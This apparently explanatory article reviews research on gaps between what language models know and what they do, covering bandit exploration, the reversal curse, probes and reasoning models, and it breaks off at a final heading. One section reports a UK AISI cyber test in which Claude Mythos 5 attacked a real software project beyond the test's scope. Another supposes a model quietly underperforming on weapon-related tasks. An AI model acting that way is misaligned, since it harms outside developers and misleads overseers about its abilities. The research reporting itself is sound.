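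Eleven open models averaged 66.7 points when the speech was in a language the character didn't know. They averaged 68.4 points in scenes where the same model had correctly answered, in a separate prompt, that the character could not understand the speech. The models also revealed the fact in many replies when the companion asked only whether the character had caught what was said, which hardly invites advice. Part of the cause may be a habit learned from fiction, which often translates foreign speech for the reader. The models revealed nearly as much when they wrote the line as the scene's author.

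Most of the leading commercial models largely avoided this error. GPT-6 Sol scored below 1 point and Claude Opus 5.5 at most 5.4, although both repeated the content in about 99% of replies or more when the character could understand it. Those controls rule out a habit of denying knowledge as the explanation, which Gu and colleagues' awareness questions could not do. Some other models' scores varied more with the prompt. In scenes with speech the character could not hear, changes to the prompt's wording and layout raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 0 to 21 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5's from 0.5 to 13.

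## Knowing the right action and taking it

A model that predicts Mary will buy the mouldy chips is predicting someone else's action, whereas an agent has to choose its own. Researchers call it a knowing–doing gap when a model states the right action, or the reason for it, and then does something else. The model may fail to use what it knows, or it may tend to act differently even when it could use that knowledge. Only the first might reflect missing understanding, since the second is like a driver who understands that speeding is dangerous and speeds anyway.

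### Buttons that the model never pressed

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured the gap with a gambling task known as a multi-armed bandit. The model presses one of several coloured buttons at each of 50 steps. Each button pays random amounts around its own fixed average, which the model is not told. To earn as much as possible, the model should mostly press the button with the highest average, but it has to try the buttons to identify that one.

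A standard rule for this problem, the upper confidence bound or UCB, gives each button a score and presses the one with the highest:

score = average reward so far + √(2 ln *t* / *n*)

Here *t* is the total number of presses so far and *n* is the number of presses of that button. (The constant 2 varies between versions.) The second term is a bonus for buttons the player knows little about. In one of the study's examples, the model had pressed green seven times for an average reward of 0.79 and blue four times for an average of 0.49. The bonus is 0.83 for green and 1.09 for blue, so their scores are almost equal, at 1.62 and 1.58. For an unpressed button, *n* is 0 and the score counts as infinite, so a player following the rule presses every button once before repeating any.

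Schmied and colleagues asked Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, to write down the rule, calculate the scores and press a button accordingly. They counted a calculation as correct if it gave the highest score to the right button, even if the numbers were slightly off. A press was greedy if it went to the best of the buttons already tried when the rule required a different one. These are the shares of all presses in 64 games:

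| | Greedy press | Right press | Other press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct calculation | 58.1% | 21.6% | 10.6% |
| Wrong calculation | 7.2% | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The paper reports that 87% of calculations were correct, although the top row adds up to about 90%. After a correct calculation, Gemma pressed greedily 64% of the time and correctly only 24% of the time. It pressed correctly just 6% of the time after a wrong calculation, so the calculation had some relation to the choice.

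Under these definitions, a press can be greedy only while some buttons are untried, because once a player has tried every button, the best tried button is the best of all. Every greedy press in the table was therefore a failure to try a new button. In those cases, the model only had to give the untried buttons an infinite score for its calculation to count as "correct".

In the example with green and blue, Gemma scored blue at 1.17, green at 1.47 and the untried buttons at infinity, with a note that it would explore them later. It then wrote that green had the highest score and pressed green. It explained that the untried buttons had priority but "green's current UCB is high enough to warrant another try". Its written reasoning was already contradictory before it acted. It is therefore somewhat generous to say that Gemma knew which button to press, since it had the scores right but drew the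 wrong conclusion from them.

Forgetting can't be the explanation, since the infinite scores were a few lines above the choice. The wording of the prompt is also an unlikely cause, because in preliminary trials the model behaved much the same when Schmied and colleagues told it outright that buttons with infinite scores were always better. It did help to have a program make the model try every button at the start of an ordinary game. The first version of the paper reports that the 27B model then played almost as well as the UCB rule. Gemma could use the information it had about the buttons, but it rarely explored to get more.

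### Training a model to explore

Schmied and colleagues then trained two smaller Gemma models, with 2 and 9 billion weights, by reinforcement learning. The models reasoned briefly in writing before each press, and the rewards from the buttons guided the training. The main measure was regret, the reward a player loses by not always pressing the best button. Training generally lowered it, though in one comparison in the appendix the 9B model did better without the training.

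With ten buttons, the 2B model tried about 40% of them before training and about 12 percentage points more afterwards. Adding a one-point bonus for the first press of each button raised the share tried from about 50% to 70%. Training also made the model less likely to repeat whichever button appeared most often in its history. When the history contained up to ten repetitions, the share of these repeat presses fell from 70% to 35%.

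The paper concludes that reinforcement learning narrows the knowing–doing gap. That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The table above describes the 27B model before any training, and the researchers published no such table for a trained model. They tried a lighter form of training on the 27B model, adjusting only a small set of added weights, but found it insufficient to improve the model's decisions. The smaller models had trouble calculating the scores at all, so the experiment measures their exploration but not their knowledge.

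A different kind of training closed most of the gap with the UCB rule. The researchers had the rule play 32,000 games and trained the 2B model to imitate them. Regret was comparable to the rule's whether the training data included the calculations behind each press or only the presses. The model trained on presses alone never had to write down a reason, like the good chess player who might not recognise the maxims that describe their play. *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents*, a 2026 study, repeatedly trains a model on low-regret series of decisions instead of having it imitate an expert.

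### Catching a liar and believing the lie

*Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026) used a game in which one of two options earns a point each round and a source reports the results. After round 4, the options may swap values, and the source may start reporting the opposite of every result. The prompt then gives the true result of one later round. If that result contradicts the source's report, the source is lying and, by the rules, will lie in every round that follows. Finally, a new pair of options, C and D, appears. If a lying source reports that C earns a point and D does not, the player should choose D.

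Nik Khah asked models in separate prompts whether the source was accurate and which of the new options pays. Two Qwen2.5 models recognised a lying source at least 93% of the time. But when they had recognised it, they chose the right new option only 12% to 20% of the time, and they treated the source's report as true in more than 80% of cases. Llama 3.1 70B chose correctly 37% to 44% of the time, so all three models did worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

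The Qwen models could reverse a report, since they were right about the new options roughly 99% of the time when the prompt stated what had happened, including whether the source was lying. Without that statement, they had to compare the record with the report, conclude that the source was lying, and then reverse what it reported about the new pair. Recognising the liar requires only the first two of these steps. The models also had to do all three without written reasoning, because Nik Khah read off the probabilities of the two answer letters. As with the reminders about what Mary knows, the models could use the fact when it was in the context, but often did not work it out and use it in a single step.

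Some of the correct accusations may not reflect knowledge either, because a model that accuses often will catch many liars regardless of what the record contains. The larger Qwen model also called an honest source a liar 38% of the time when nothing had changed, and 58% of the time when the options had swapped.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, let a model reason before it acted. The open model gpt-oss-20b had to cross a small grid, pick up a key and pass through a locked door. The researchers estimated its beliefs about its position from its internal activity, and inferred how much it valued each position from the moves it made. They define the belief–action gap as

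(expected value of the best move) − (expected value of the move taken)

with both values calculated from the model's estimated beliefs. Suppose the beliefs give an 80% chance that the agent is in a place where moving left is worth 1, and a 20% chance that it is somewhere left is worth nothing. Moving up is worth 0.5 in both places. Left has an expected value of 0.8, so an agent that moves up has a gap of 0.3.

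Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned. It is plausible that reasoning narrows the gap, but both figures depend on a weak estimate of what the model values. The values inferred for moves without reasoning predicted only 29.2% of new moves, compared with about 25% for guessing among the four directions. The values inferred for moves after reasoning predicted 45.2%.

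Questions in words provide plainer evidence. At many points in the model's reasoning, Okcu and colleagues made it choose a move and also asked it six questions about the current situation. Its preferred move changed from a good one to a bad one 161 times, and in 66 of these cases all six answers stayed correct. The model had not lost track of those facts, although it may have lost track of the route, which the questions did not cover. In three cases, it correctly reported that a wall blocked one direction and moved in that direction anyway. No plan could justify such a move, but the researchers present these cases as illustrations and do not give a rate.

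### Answering a question that has no answer

A language model can answer a flawed question without objecting, yet identify the flaw when asked about it. GPT-4 was asked how many club cards are left in a pile of 543 after Jake takes 561 and puts 111 back. It answered 93, which is 543 − 561 + 111. When asked whether the question had a problem, it replied that Jake could not hold more club cards than there were. The example comes from *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues, 2026), which collected thousands of flawed science questions from students and tested four models on 1,000 of them. The table gives the share of questions in which each model pointed out a flaw.

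| Model | Asked whether there is an issue | Asked to answer, with a hint that there may be issues | Asked to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.1% | 48.6% | 34.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95.0% | 40.1% | 10.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.8% | 24.5% | 14.0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 75.2% | 27.8% | 10.2% |

All the test questions were flawed, so a model that always reported an issue would score 100% on the direct question. Without sound questions for comparison, we can't tell how much of the 95% reflects recognition of the flaws. A model can also object to a question without identifying the actual error. One question wrongly said that geologists look for oil in folds called synclines (the usual traps are anticlines). When asked directly, GPT-4 complained about the grammar and said the question mixed two concepts, but it did not mention this mistake.

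The gap is too large for this to explain all of it. Ahn and colleagues looked for causes in 646 pairs of GPT-4's replies. In about 35%, the model went straight to the arithmetic without checking whether the question made sense. In about 25%, it answered the part that could be answered. In another 12% or so, it seemed to favor a helpful-sounding reply over admitting that the question was flawed. The first pattern is a failure to apply knowledge, while the other two are closer to conversational habits. A polite human expert might also pass over a false remark and answer the sensible half of a question.

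To change this habit, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-72B on its own outputs. For each flawed question, the training data contained the model's ordinary answer and its verdict on the question, each preceded by a marker identifying it. The trained model therefore has to choose between answering and objecting before it writes anything else. The share of flaws it pointed out without a hint rose from 10.8% to 67.8%. Its score on a test of hard but sound science questions barely changed, so it had not just learned to object to everything. Because the verdicts came from Qwen itself, the model already had most of what it needed to point out the flaws before this training.

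### Naming a treatment without choosing it

Declining to commit to one action can also be better. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to make 2,005 decisions about cancer care. In 3.1% to 9.1% of cases, depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned the correct next step but the final decision was wrong or only partly right. This happened most with cautious models such as Qwen 3.6-Plus. Typically, the guideline allowed two or three treatments, and the model listed them all and asked for more information.

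Mentioning the right treatment in a list is weak evidence of knowing that it is right. A program scored the answers by matching text. Two cancer specialists agreed with 93% of the verdicts they checked, but they checked only the final verdicts, not the gap between knowing the right treatment and choosing it. The paper is also unclear about what a model should do when several treatments are permitted. It describes these items as a test of picking the treatment that suits the patient, but elsewhere counts them among the 84% of guideline items that require more information before acting.

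Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the smallest gap, 3.1%, but also the lowest accuracy on the guideline items. It committed to actions more readily, often to the wrong ones. Its rate of unsafe or premature commitments was 20.9%, compared with 4.2% to 7.7% for the seven cautious models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training could close the gap, but a model can also close it by committing too readily.

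### Unable, or not disposed to

In the studies above, the model gains nothing by failing to act on what it knows. In a 2026 incident, a model may have been able to act on what it knew but not inclined to do so.

During a UK AI Security Institute test of hacking skills, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real open-source software project outside the test. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the institute found 19 out-of-scope actions in 122 runs across seven models, which had internet access and no filters against misuse. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* adds that the institute found no resulting harm and does not consider the test conditions typical of commercial use.

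An attack alone does not show what the model knew. To find out, a tester would have to ask the same model, in a separate prompt, whether such an attack would be harmful.

If the model answered yes, it might have known better and attacked anyway, but it might also never have considered the harm while it was busy with the task, just as GPT-4 never checked the number of cards. Or it might not have believed that the target was real. Anthropic explains that in four other incidents the instructions described a simulation without internet access, although the models were online. A model that believes such instructions can attack without going against its own judgement about real victims. Putting the model's own verdict on the attack into its context before it acts, as Gu and colleagues did with their reminders, would help to separate these explanations. If the attacks stopped, the model had probably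 failed to apply what it knew. Continued attacks would be hard to explain except by the model's dispositions, unless it still believed the target was fictional.

Each of these explanations is consistent with the model understanding what harm is. Its separate answer would be fairly good evidence that it does, and the attack would still be evidence about how safe the model is to use.

A tester can also look for unwillingness by changing a task's purpose while keeping the required skill the same. For example, a model might complete 60% of a large set of coding tasks presented as work on a video game, but only 40% of closely matched tasks presented as work on a weapon.

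A lack of ability could explain why the model fails many tasks under either description, but it can't easily explain the difference between 60% and 40%. If the model objects to weapons, it could refuse openly, and nobody would mistake the refusal for incompetence.

If the model instead does worse work without saying so, it is acting on its judgement but failing to be honest. A tester who saw only the 40% would underestimate what the model can do, and the model's account of its work would not correct the mistake.

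## What happens inside the model when the abilities separate

Researchers can rarely tell from a wrong answer whether a model lacks a piece of knowledge or has it but does not use it. They can get better evidence by training a model on invented facts, so that they know exactly what it has read. They can also measure and change a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute from the context each time it processes a token.

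### Facts that work in only one direction

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 on sentences about invented people, such as one naming Daphne Barrington as the director of "A Journey Through Time". The name always came first in one set of 30 facts, and the description always came first in another. A third set gave each fact in both orders, to teach the model that such sentences work both ways. Each fact was paraphrased 30 times in each order used.

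When the description came first in training, GPT-3 named the person from the description 96.7% of the time but gave the description from the name only 0.1% of the time. On name-first facts, it scored 50.0% in the trained order, partly because a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name, and 0.0% in reverse. When asked who directed the film, the model assigned Daphne Barrington's name no higher probability than a random name from the training data.

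GPT-4 showed a similar imbalance for real people. It could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. The researchers asked it for the parents of 1,000 celebrities and got 1,573 correct pairs (79%). When they asked about the same pairs in reverse, GPT-4 named the child in only 33% of cases, even with ten attempts at each question. It may have failed some of these questions because it was trained to avoid discussing private individuals, but Meta's Llama-1 models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

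Models easily reverse a fact that is in the prompt, so they have the logic they need. Berglund and colleagues suggest that they fail to reverse facts learned in training because of how training adjusts the weights. Training on a sentence of the form "A is B" makes B more probable after A, but it doesn't reward predicting A after B.

### Reciting a fact and using it

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, found the same failure in models they trained from scratch, and also tested simpler uses of stored facts. They wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people, including Anya Briar Forger, who was born on October 2, 1996 and studied communications. They trained the model on five versions of each biography, with different wording and the sentences in random order. It could then state almost everyone's birth date and 98% of their majors.

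The researchers next trained the model to answer questions about up to half of these people and tested it on the other half. Some questions were about birth months. For others, they gave each of 100 majors an arbitrary "luckiness" from 0 to 99. The model either answered at once or first wrote down the relevant month or major. These are the results after training on 50,000 people:

| Question | Baseline | Answering at once | Writing the fact first |
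|---|---|---|---|
| Was she born in an even month? | 50.0% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Was she born in a later month than someone else? | 54.2% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
| What is the luckiness of her major, modulo 5? | 20.0% | 31.6% | 99.3% |
| Is her major luckier than someone else's? | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |
| By how much? | 1.0% | 1.1% | 98.4% |

The model had stored the majors and could compare them once they were written out, but it could hardly do both in a single step. Training it to write the major first did not help when it had to answer immediately, and its accuracy on the "luckier" question was then 55.0%. Allen-Zhu and Li note that GPT-4 can determine, without writing down the sum, whether two small numbers in the prompt add up to an even number, so the difficulty concerns facts stored in the weights.

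A model could give a full birth date correctly but fail to give the year alone. In its training text, the year always followed the month and day, and the model apparently had to write those before it could give the year.

The top row of the table is a reason for caution about the paper's frequent use of "cannot". With enough examples, the model did learn to classify months directly, but very inefficiently. After training on 10,000 people, it reached only 75.9% accuracy at sorting twelve months into two groups. "Cannot" is easier to defend for majors, where accuracy barely beat guessing even with 2.5 million training examples and larger models.

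### Later work on stored facts

Allen-Zhu and Li's further conclusion that generative language models "cannot perform inverse knowledge search, period" has not held up as a general claim. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on one reversal task for GLM, a model that learns by filling in blanks, compared with 0% for Llama. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues greatly improved models' performance on reversal tasks by training them on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact.

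Both remedies change how the model trains. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) kept ordinary training but added sentences that contain no new information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". A model with a billion weights then answered 50% of reverse questions, up from almost none. For a model with one layer, they prove that the added sentences change which solution training reaches. The simplest weights that fit both these sentences and facts such as "Alice's husband is Bob" also link Bob back to Alice. The proof makes the idealised assumption that the model represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband".

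A reversal test also has to ask for something that follows from the original fact. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping A and B in "A is B" is not always valid. For example, a model that learns that a poodle is a dog should not conclude that a dog is a poodle.

A correct reverse answer does not prove that a model has connected the two directions of a fact. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) studied two training methods that hide words for the model to fill in. The models correctly answered 86.4% and 45.0% of reverse questions about invented celebrities, but both figures fell to zero if training never hid the name that the reverse question asks for. The activations for a fact and for its reverse also stayed far apart, which suggests that the model stores two separate entries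 rather than one fact it can use in both directions. The researchers looked only for simple linear relations between the two, so a more complicated link is still possible.

Reverse questions remain difficult for much stronger models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as encoded if the model could supply it after reading the text that precedes it in the article, typically about 100 words. It counted as known if the model answered four questions about it correctly without that text, two in each direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25% to 33% of them without written reasoning.

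The standard for knowing is stricter than the standard for encoding, because it requires four successes out of four rather than one out of two. If a model passed each question with probability 0.93, independently, it would pass all four only 75% of the time. Still, the failures were concentrated in obscure facts and reverse questions. In multiple-choice tests, the models recognised the answers to reverse questions just as well as the answers to direct ones. So when the models failed reverse questions, they had the information but couldn't produce it from the reversed wording.

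### Adding one way and describing another

A model can also use one process to do a task and another to describe it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. The researchers trained a second network to imitate the model's calculations using units called features, most of which represent one recognisable thing. They could then trace which features activated which others, leading to the answer.

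Claude added 36 and 59 using two paths at once. One used the rough sizes of the numbers to estimate that the sum was near 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ended in 5. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the estimate only had to be within five of the right answer for the combined result to be 95.

The researchers also checked that the last-digit path affects what the model writes. The same features were active when Claude worked out the year of a journal article from its volume number, 36. When the researchers replaced the "6 + 9" feature with the "9 + 9" feature, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

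When a user then asked Claude how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the tracing showed no sign of it. Anthropic suggests that models learn to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people have written, but have to learn to do sums "in their heads" without such a guide.

Claude got the sum right and described a method that works, but it wasn't the method Claude had just used. People often misdescribe their own reasoning too. The case is good evidence that a correct explanation need not come from the mechanism that produced the answer. It gives little evidence that Claude doesn't understand addition. The explanation may be accurate at other times, such as when Claude writes a sum out in columns.

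Anthropic acknowledges that the tracing method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it finds may be an artifact of the tools. The result supports Zhang's view that models learn to explain a calculation separately from learning to perform it, but not the further claim that the two abilities must stay separate.

Some tasks that look different share a mechanism. Queloz and Beckmann describe work by Feucht and colleagues (2026), who found that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same 28 neurons to add plain numbers, months, weekdays and hours. To find the month eight months after June, the model adds 8 and 6 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 to February.

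### Information that a probe can read

In the addition case, the researchers showed that the features they found influenced the answer. Other studies show only that a model's activations contain some information. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested the small open model Qwen 2.5 7B on 400 patient messages and case descriptions. Physicians had judged 144 of them hazardous, for example because of a dangerous drug interaction, and the other 256 benign. The model's written replies flagged 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45.1%.

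The researchers also trained a probe, a simple classifier that sees only the model's activations. It calculates

P(hazard) = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*)

where **h** is the list of activations at one layer, **w** and *b* are numbers learned from the physicians' labels, and σ turns the result into a probability. At the best layer, the probe separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUROC of 98.2%.

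The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen hazardous case a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, counting a tie as half. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

Unlike the AUROC, a detection rate depends on the threshold, the score above which a case is flagged. Suppose a probe gives three hazardous cases scores of 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40, and three benign ones 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20. Every hazardous case scores higher than every benign one, so the AUROC is 100%. With a threshold of 0.50, the detection rate is zero. With a threshold of 0.05, the detection rate and the false alarm rate are both 100%.

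Basu and colleagues subtract the model's detection rate of 45.1% from the probe's score of 98.2% and report a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model knows and what it does. A fairer comparison is the share of all 400 cases that each classified correctly, which was 96% for the probe and 70% for the written replies. Part of that difference comes from the scoring. A program searched the replies for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed third-person advice, such as contacting the patient's healthcare provider. With a better list of phrases, the model's detection rate rose to 72.9%.

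The probe's task may also have been easier than it seems. Of the 144 hazards, 132 came from the half of the cases that a physician had written for the study, while 188 of the 256 benign cases were real messages. A classifier that simply called every physician-written case hazardous would reach an AUROC of 83%. The probe reached 96% at the first of the model's 28 layers, before most of the model's processing, so it may have relied heavily on vocabulary and style.

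Even a flawless probe would not show that the model knew which cases were hazardous. The probe was trained on physicians' labels that the model never received, and it could be detecting information in the activations that no later layer uses. Similarly, a spam filter can identify spam from the words in an email without the email containing a judgement that it is spam.

To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers have to change that information inside the model and see whether the output changes. Queloz and Beckmann describe one such test, in which researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the symptoms of a pregnant patient with high blood pressure. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, became active although the prompt did not contain the word, and Claude suggested asking about visual disturbances. When the researchers suppressed those features, Claude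 suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a rival diagnosis, so the preeclampsia diagnosis had affected the original output.

Basu and colleagues tried several interventions of this kind and mostly failed. They found 3,695 features associated with hazards in Qwen, but setting the top 20 to the levels typical of detected hazards changed none of the model's verdicts on hazardous cases. Their best method pushed the activations in the direction that distinguished detected hazards from missed ones. At its strongest setting, this corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards but made the model miss 4 of the 65 it had caught. False alarms also matter in judging this result, because a model that flagged everything would correct all 79.

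The failures could mean that Qwen had the information but did not use it, or that the probe was reading cues the model never used. They fit both explanations equally well. The interventions also changed only one layer at a time, so later layers may have compensated.

### Several mechanisms and one answer

The philosophers Queloz and Beckmann published a general account of such cases in September 2026. Inside a language model, many components work in parallel. Each reads from a shared running record and adds its result to it, and no central component resolves conflicts between their results. Queloz and Beckmann compare this to a jury whose members are replaced every morning and leave their notes on a table for the next panel. They call the condition polyphony because many voices of uneven quality contribute to a single output.

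A model may also have several mechanisms that can do the same job. Chen and colleagues (2026), cited by Queloz and Beckmann, searched GPT-2 twenty times for a small circuit (a group of components that together carry out a procedure) that could perform a task on its own, and found many with little overlap. A researcher who finds one such circuit inactive therefore can't conclude that the model is guessing. Finding a crude shortcut doesn't rule out a sound method either. Claude's rough estimate of 92 can't give the exact answer alone, but it can when combined with the last digit.

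On this account, a model understands what it is doing in a particular case if the case correctly activates sound circuitry and that circuitry controls the output. Circuitry is sound if its mechanisms track the structure of the subject well enough to be reliable. When a model fails, it may lack such circuitry, but Queloz and Beckmann describe four other possibilities.

The knowledge may be dormant. Llama-3 does arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb, each active only for certain ranges of numbers. This is the least convincing of the four explanations, because one could just as well say that the model has learned arithmetic only for those ranges.

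The relevant knowledge may be active but misapplied. Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on the turns taken by Manhattan taxis. It nearly always chose legal turns, but its occasional errors implied impossible streets, and the researchers concluded that it had not learned the real map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas later recovered an accurate map from the model's activations. They traced the errors to the mechanism that marks the taxi's position, because its signal became too weak on unusually long trips and detours. Recovering a map from activations raises the same worry as the hazard probe, so the explanation of the errors matters more than the map.

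A model may also fail because other mechanisms outweigh one that works correctly. Some models contain a mechanism that detects whether an argument is logically valid, but other mechanisms respond to whether its content is plausible. As a result, the models are less likely to accept a valid argument concluding that some apples are institutions than a valid one concluding that all apples are fruits. In a study by Rai and colleagues (2025), strengthening the reliable mechanisms raised accuracy at balancing parentheses from about zero to nearly 100%. This is the best evidence for the account, because the intervention only strengthened mechanisms the model already had.

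Finally, the model may lack enough computation to answer without writing out its reasoning. The biography experiments fit this explanation well, since the model could compare two majors almost perfectly after writing them down.

Polyphony also makes success harder to interpret. Eshuijs and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. It usually classified them correctly, but it relied partly on the actors' names, and changing a name often reversed the verdict.

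### An illusion or a lack of control

Mancoridis and colleagues regard GPT-4o's failure to write in the ABAB rhyme scheme it had just explained as a sign that its understanding was an illusion. Queloz and Beckmann instead think GPT-4o had the relevant knowledge and could use it to explain the scheme and spot the bad rhyme, but that this knowledge did not have enough control over its writing.

Both sides agree that a correct explanation doesn't guarantee correct use, but they disagree about what to call the abilities that are present. Queloz and Beckmann admit that one can't determine from the answers alone whether the mechanism for choosing a rhyme was missing, dormant, misapplied or outweighed by other mechanisms. Nobody has published a trace of GPT-4o's activations on that poem, so their reading is a plausible hypothesis.

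Researchers could use this kind of explanation too easily, attributing almost any failure to a good mechanism that had too little influence on the output. The explanation is informative only when they can find the mechanism and show that strengthening it removes the errors, as in the parentheses study. A failed attempt is harder to interpret, as the hazard study shows, because the researchers may have changed the wrong thing.

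Most of the evidence also comes from small models. Queloz and Beckmann take it as proof that such mechanisms can form, and argue that larger models should be at least as capable of forming them. Their argument is reasonable, but it doesn't establish which mechanisms control the answers of the largest models, which are too complex for anyone to reverse-engineer fully.

One objection is that human minds are divided too. Marvin Minsky described the mind as a society of simple agents, and Daniel Kahneman distinguished fast from slow thinking. If people still count as understanding things, it is unclear why models need their own concept of understanding. Queloz and Beckmann accept that brains do many things at once, but reply that people's abilities still usually go together, partly because people use outside help, such as pen and paper, to make their knowledge cohere. This reply depends on how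 closely those abilities go together in people, which the Potemkin study did not measure. If people who can explain a rhyme scheme also often failed to write in it, there would be much less reason to give models a separate concept of understanding.

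## Whether larger models and reasoning training close the gaps

Some gaps nearly disappear when a model writes out intermediate steps, as Allen-Zhu and Li found in experiments on invented biographies. Reasoning models write out such steps without being asked, and larger models can do more without writing them out.

Suppose an older model defined the haiku correctly but misclassified a quarter of the poems in a test, and a newer model defines it correctly and misclassifies none. The gap may have closed, or the poems may be too easy to reveal a remaining gap. A gap can also close on easier problems and remain on harder ones. Reasoning training lets models solve Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more disks, but they still fail at sizes for which they can write a correct program.

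### Fewer contradictions, more grading errors

Mancoridis and colleagues ran two automated tests on ordinary and reasoning models, and the tests gave opposite results. In both columns, a score of 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than guessing.

| Model | Incoherence score | Automated potemkin rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 0.46 |
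| o1-mini (reasoning) | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 0.03 | 0.66 |

The DeepSeek pair is the better comparison because DeepSeek built both models on the same base model, whereas the OpenAI models probably differ in size and many other ways. The standard errors are between 0.01 and 0.06, so chance probably doesn't explain either pattern.

In the incoherence test, a reasoning model can count a haiku's syllables before giving it as an example, so fewer of its examples fail. Its answers will therefore contradict each other less often, even if it is no better at judging poems.

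In the other test, a model has to plant a subtle error in an answer and later catch it. If o3-mini accepted every answer it had meant to be correct, its rate of 0.66 would mean it missed 66% of its planted errors, compared with 46% for GPT-4o. A model that hides errors better would then get a worse score. Alternatively, reasoning models may reject more of their own correct answers because they find more to object to during a long review. They may also write harder questions, in which case the gap has moved to harder content. Separate error rates for the original and altered answers would help distinguish these explanations.

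The hand-labelled benchmark avoids some of these problems because the models did not write the classification questions. R1 did better than V3 at classification, with a potemkin rate of 0.47 against 0.57. The two were about equal at writing examples (0.39 for R1 and 0.38 for V3), and R1 did worse at editing (0.52 against 0.36). Reasoning training therefore seems to have made R1 contradict itself less without making it clearly better at applying concepts.

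Newer models are not reliably more coherent. In one of Mancoridis and Hitzig's tests, a model gives a correct answer with a deliberately wrong explanation, then has to recognise that the explanation is wrong. On their scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, GPT-4o scored 1.00 and GPT-5 scored −0.05. In another test, a model lists examples of a concept and then judges whether they are all valid. GPT-4o scored at least 0.75, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.48, meaning it rejected about three quarters of its own lists.

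One doubtful entry can justify rejecting a list, so a stricter judge or a longer list will lower the score. The tests also leave out multiple-choice questions that a model first answered incorrectly. A stronger model is therefore tested on more of the hard questions, so its score is hard to compare with a weaker model's.

### Larger models and the mouldy chips

Gu and colleagues asked models three questions about stories involving people like Mary, who buys chips without knowing they are mouldy. Larger models did better on two of the questions but often did worse on the third.

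| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.1% | 38.5% | 54.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 93.0% | 40.6% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 98.6% | 58.8% | 32.5% |
| o1, high reasoning effort | 98.7% | 60.2% | 33.3% |

The small Llama model's 54.6% on judgment is close to guessing, so it doesn't show a better grasp of what is reasonable. The large model wrongly calls actions like Mary's purchase unreasonable nine times out of ten. Whatever causes this mistake seems to affect the larger model more consistently.

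Reasoning training helped some models a great deal, but the benefit did not grow steadily. The finished o1 was 25 points less accurate at predicting behaviour than its preview version, and the later GPT-5 reached only 64.4%. Telling o1 to reason harder added less than two points, within the margin of error. What a model reasons about probably matters more than how long it reasons, as GPT-4o's answer about the hidden snake suggests.

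Results on other theory-of-mind tests are similarly mixed. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compares reasoning models with ordinary models from the same series. The reasoning models did better on the ToMBench benchmark, but the ordinary models scored higher in every pairing on ToMATO and in most pairings on Hi-ToM. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) attributes recent progress mainly to models becoming more powerful overall, and partly to reasoning models being harder to confuse with oddly worded prompts. If that is right, reasoning helps models use an ability they largely had already.

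### Knowing when to use a tool

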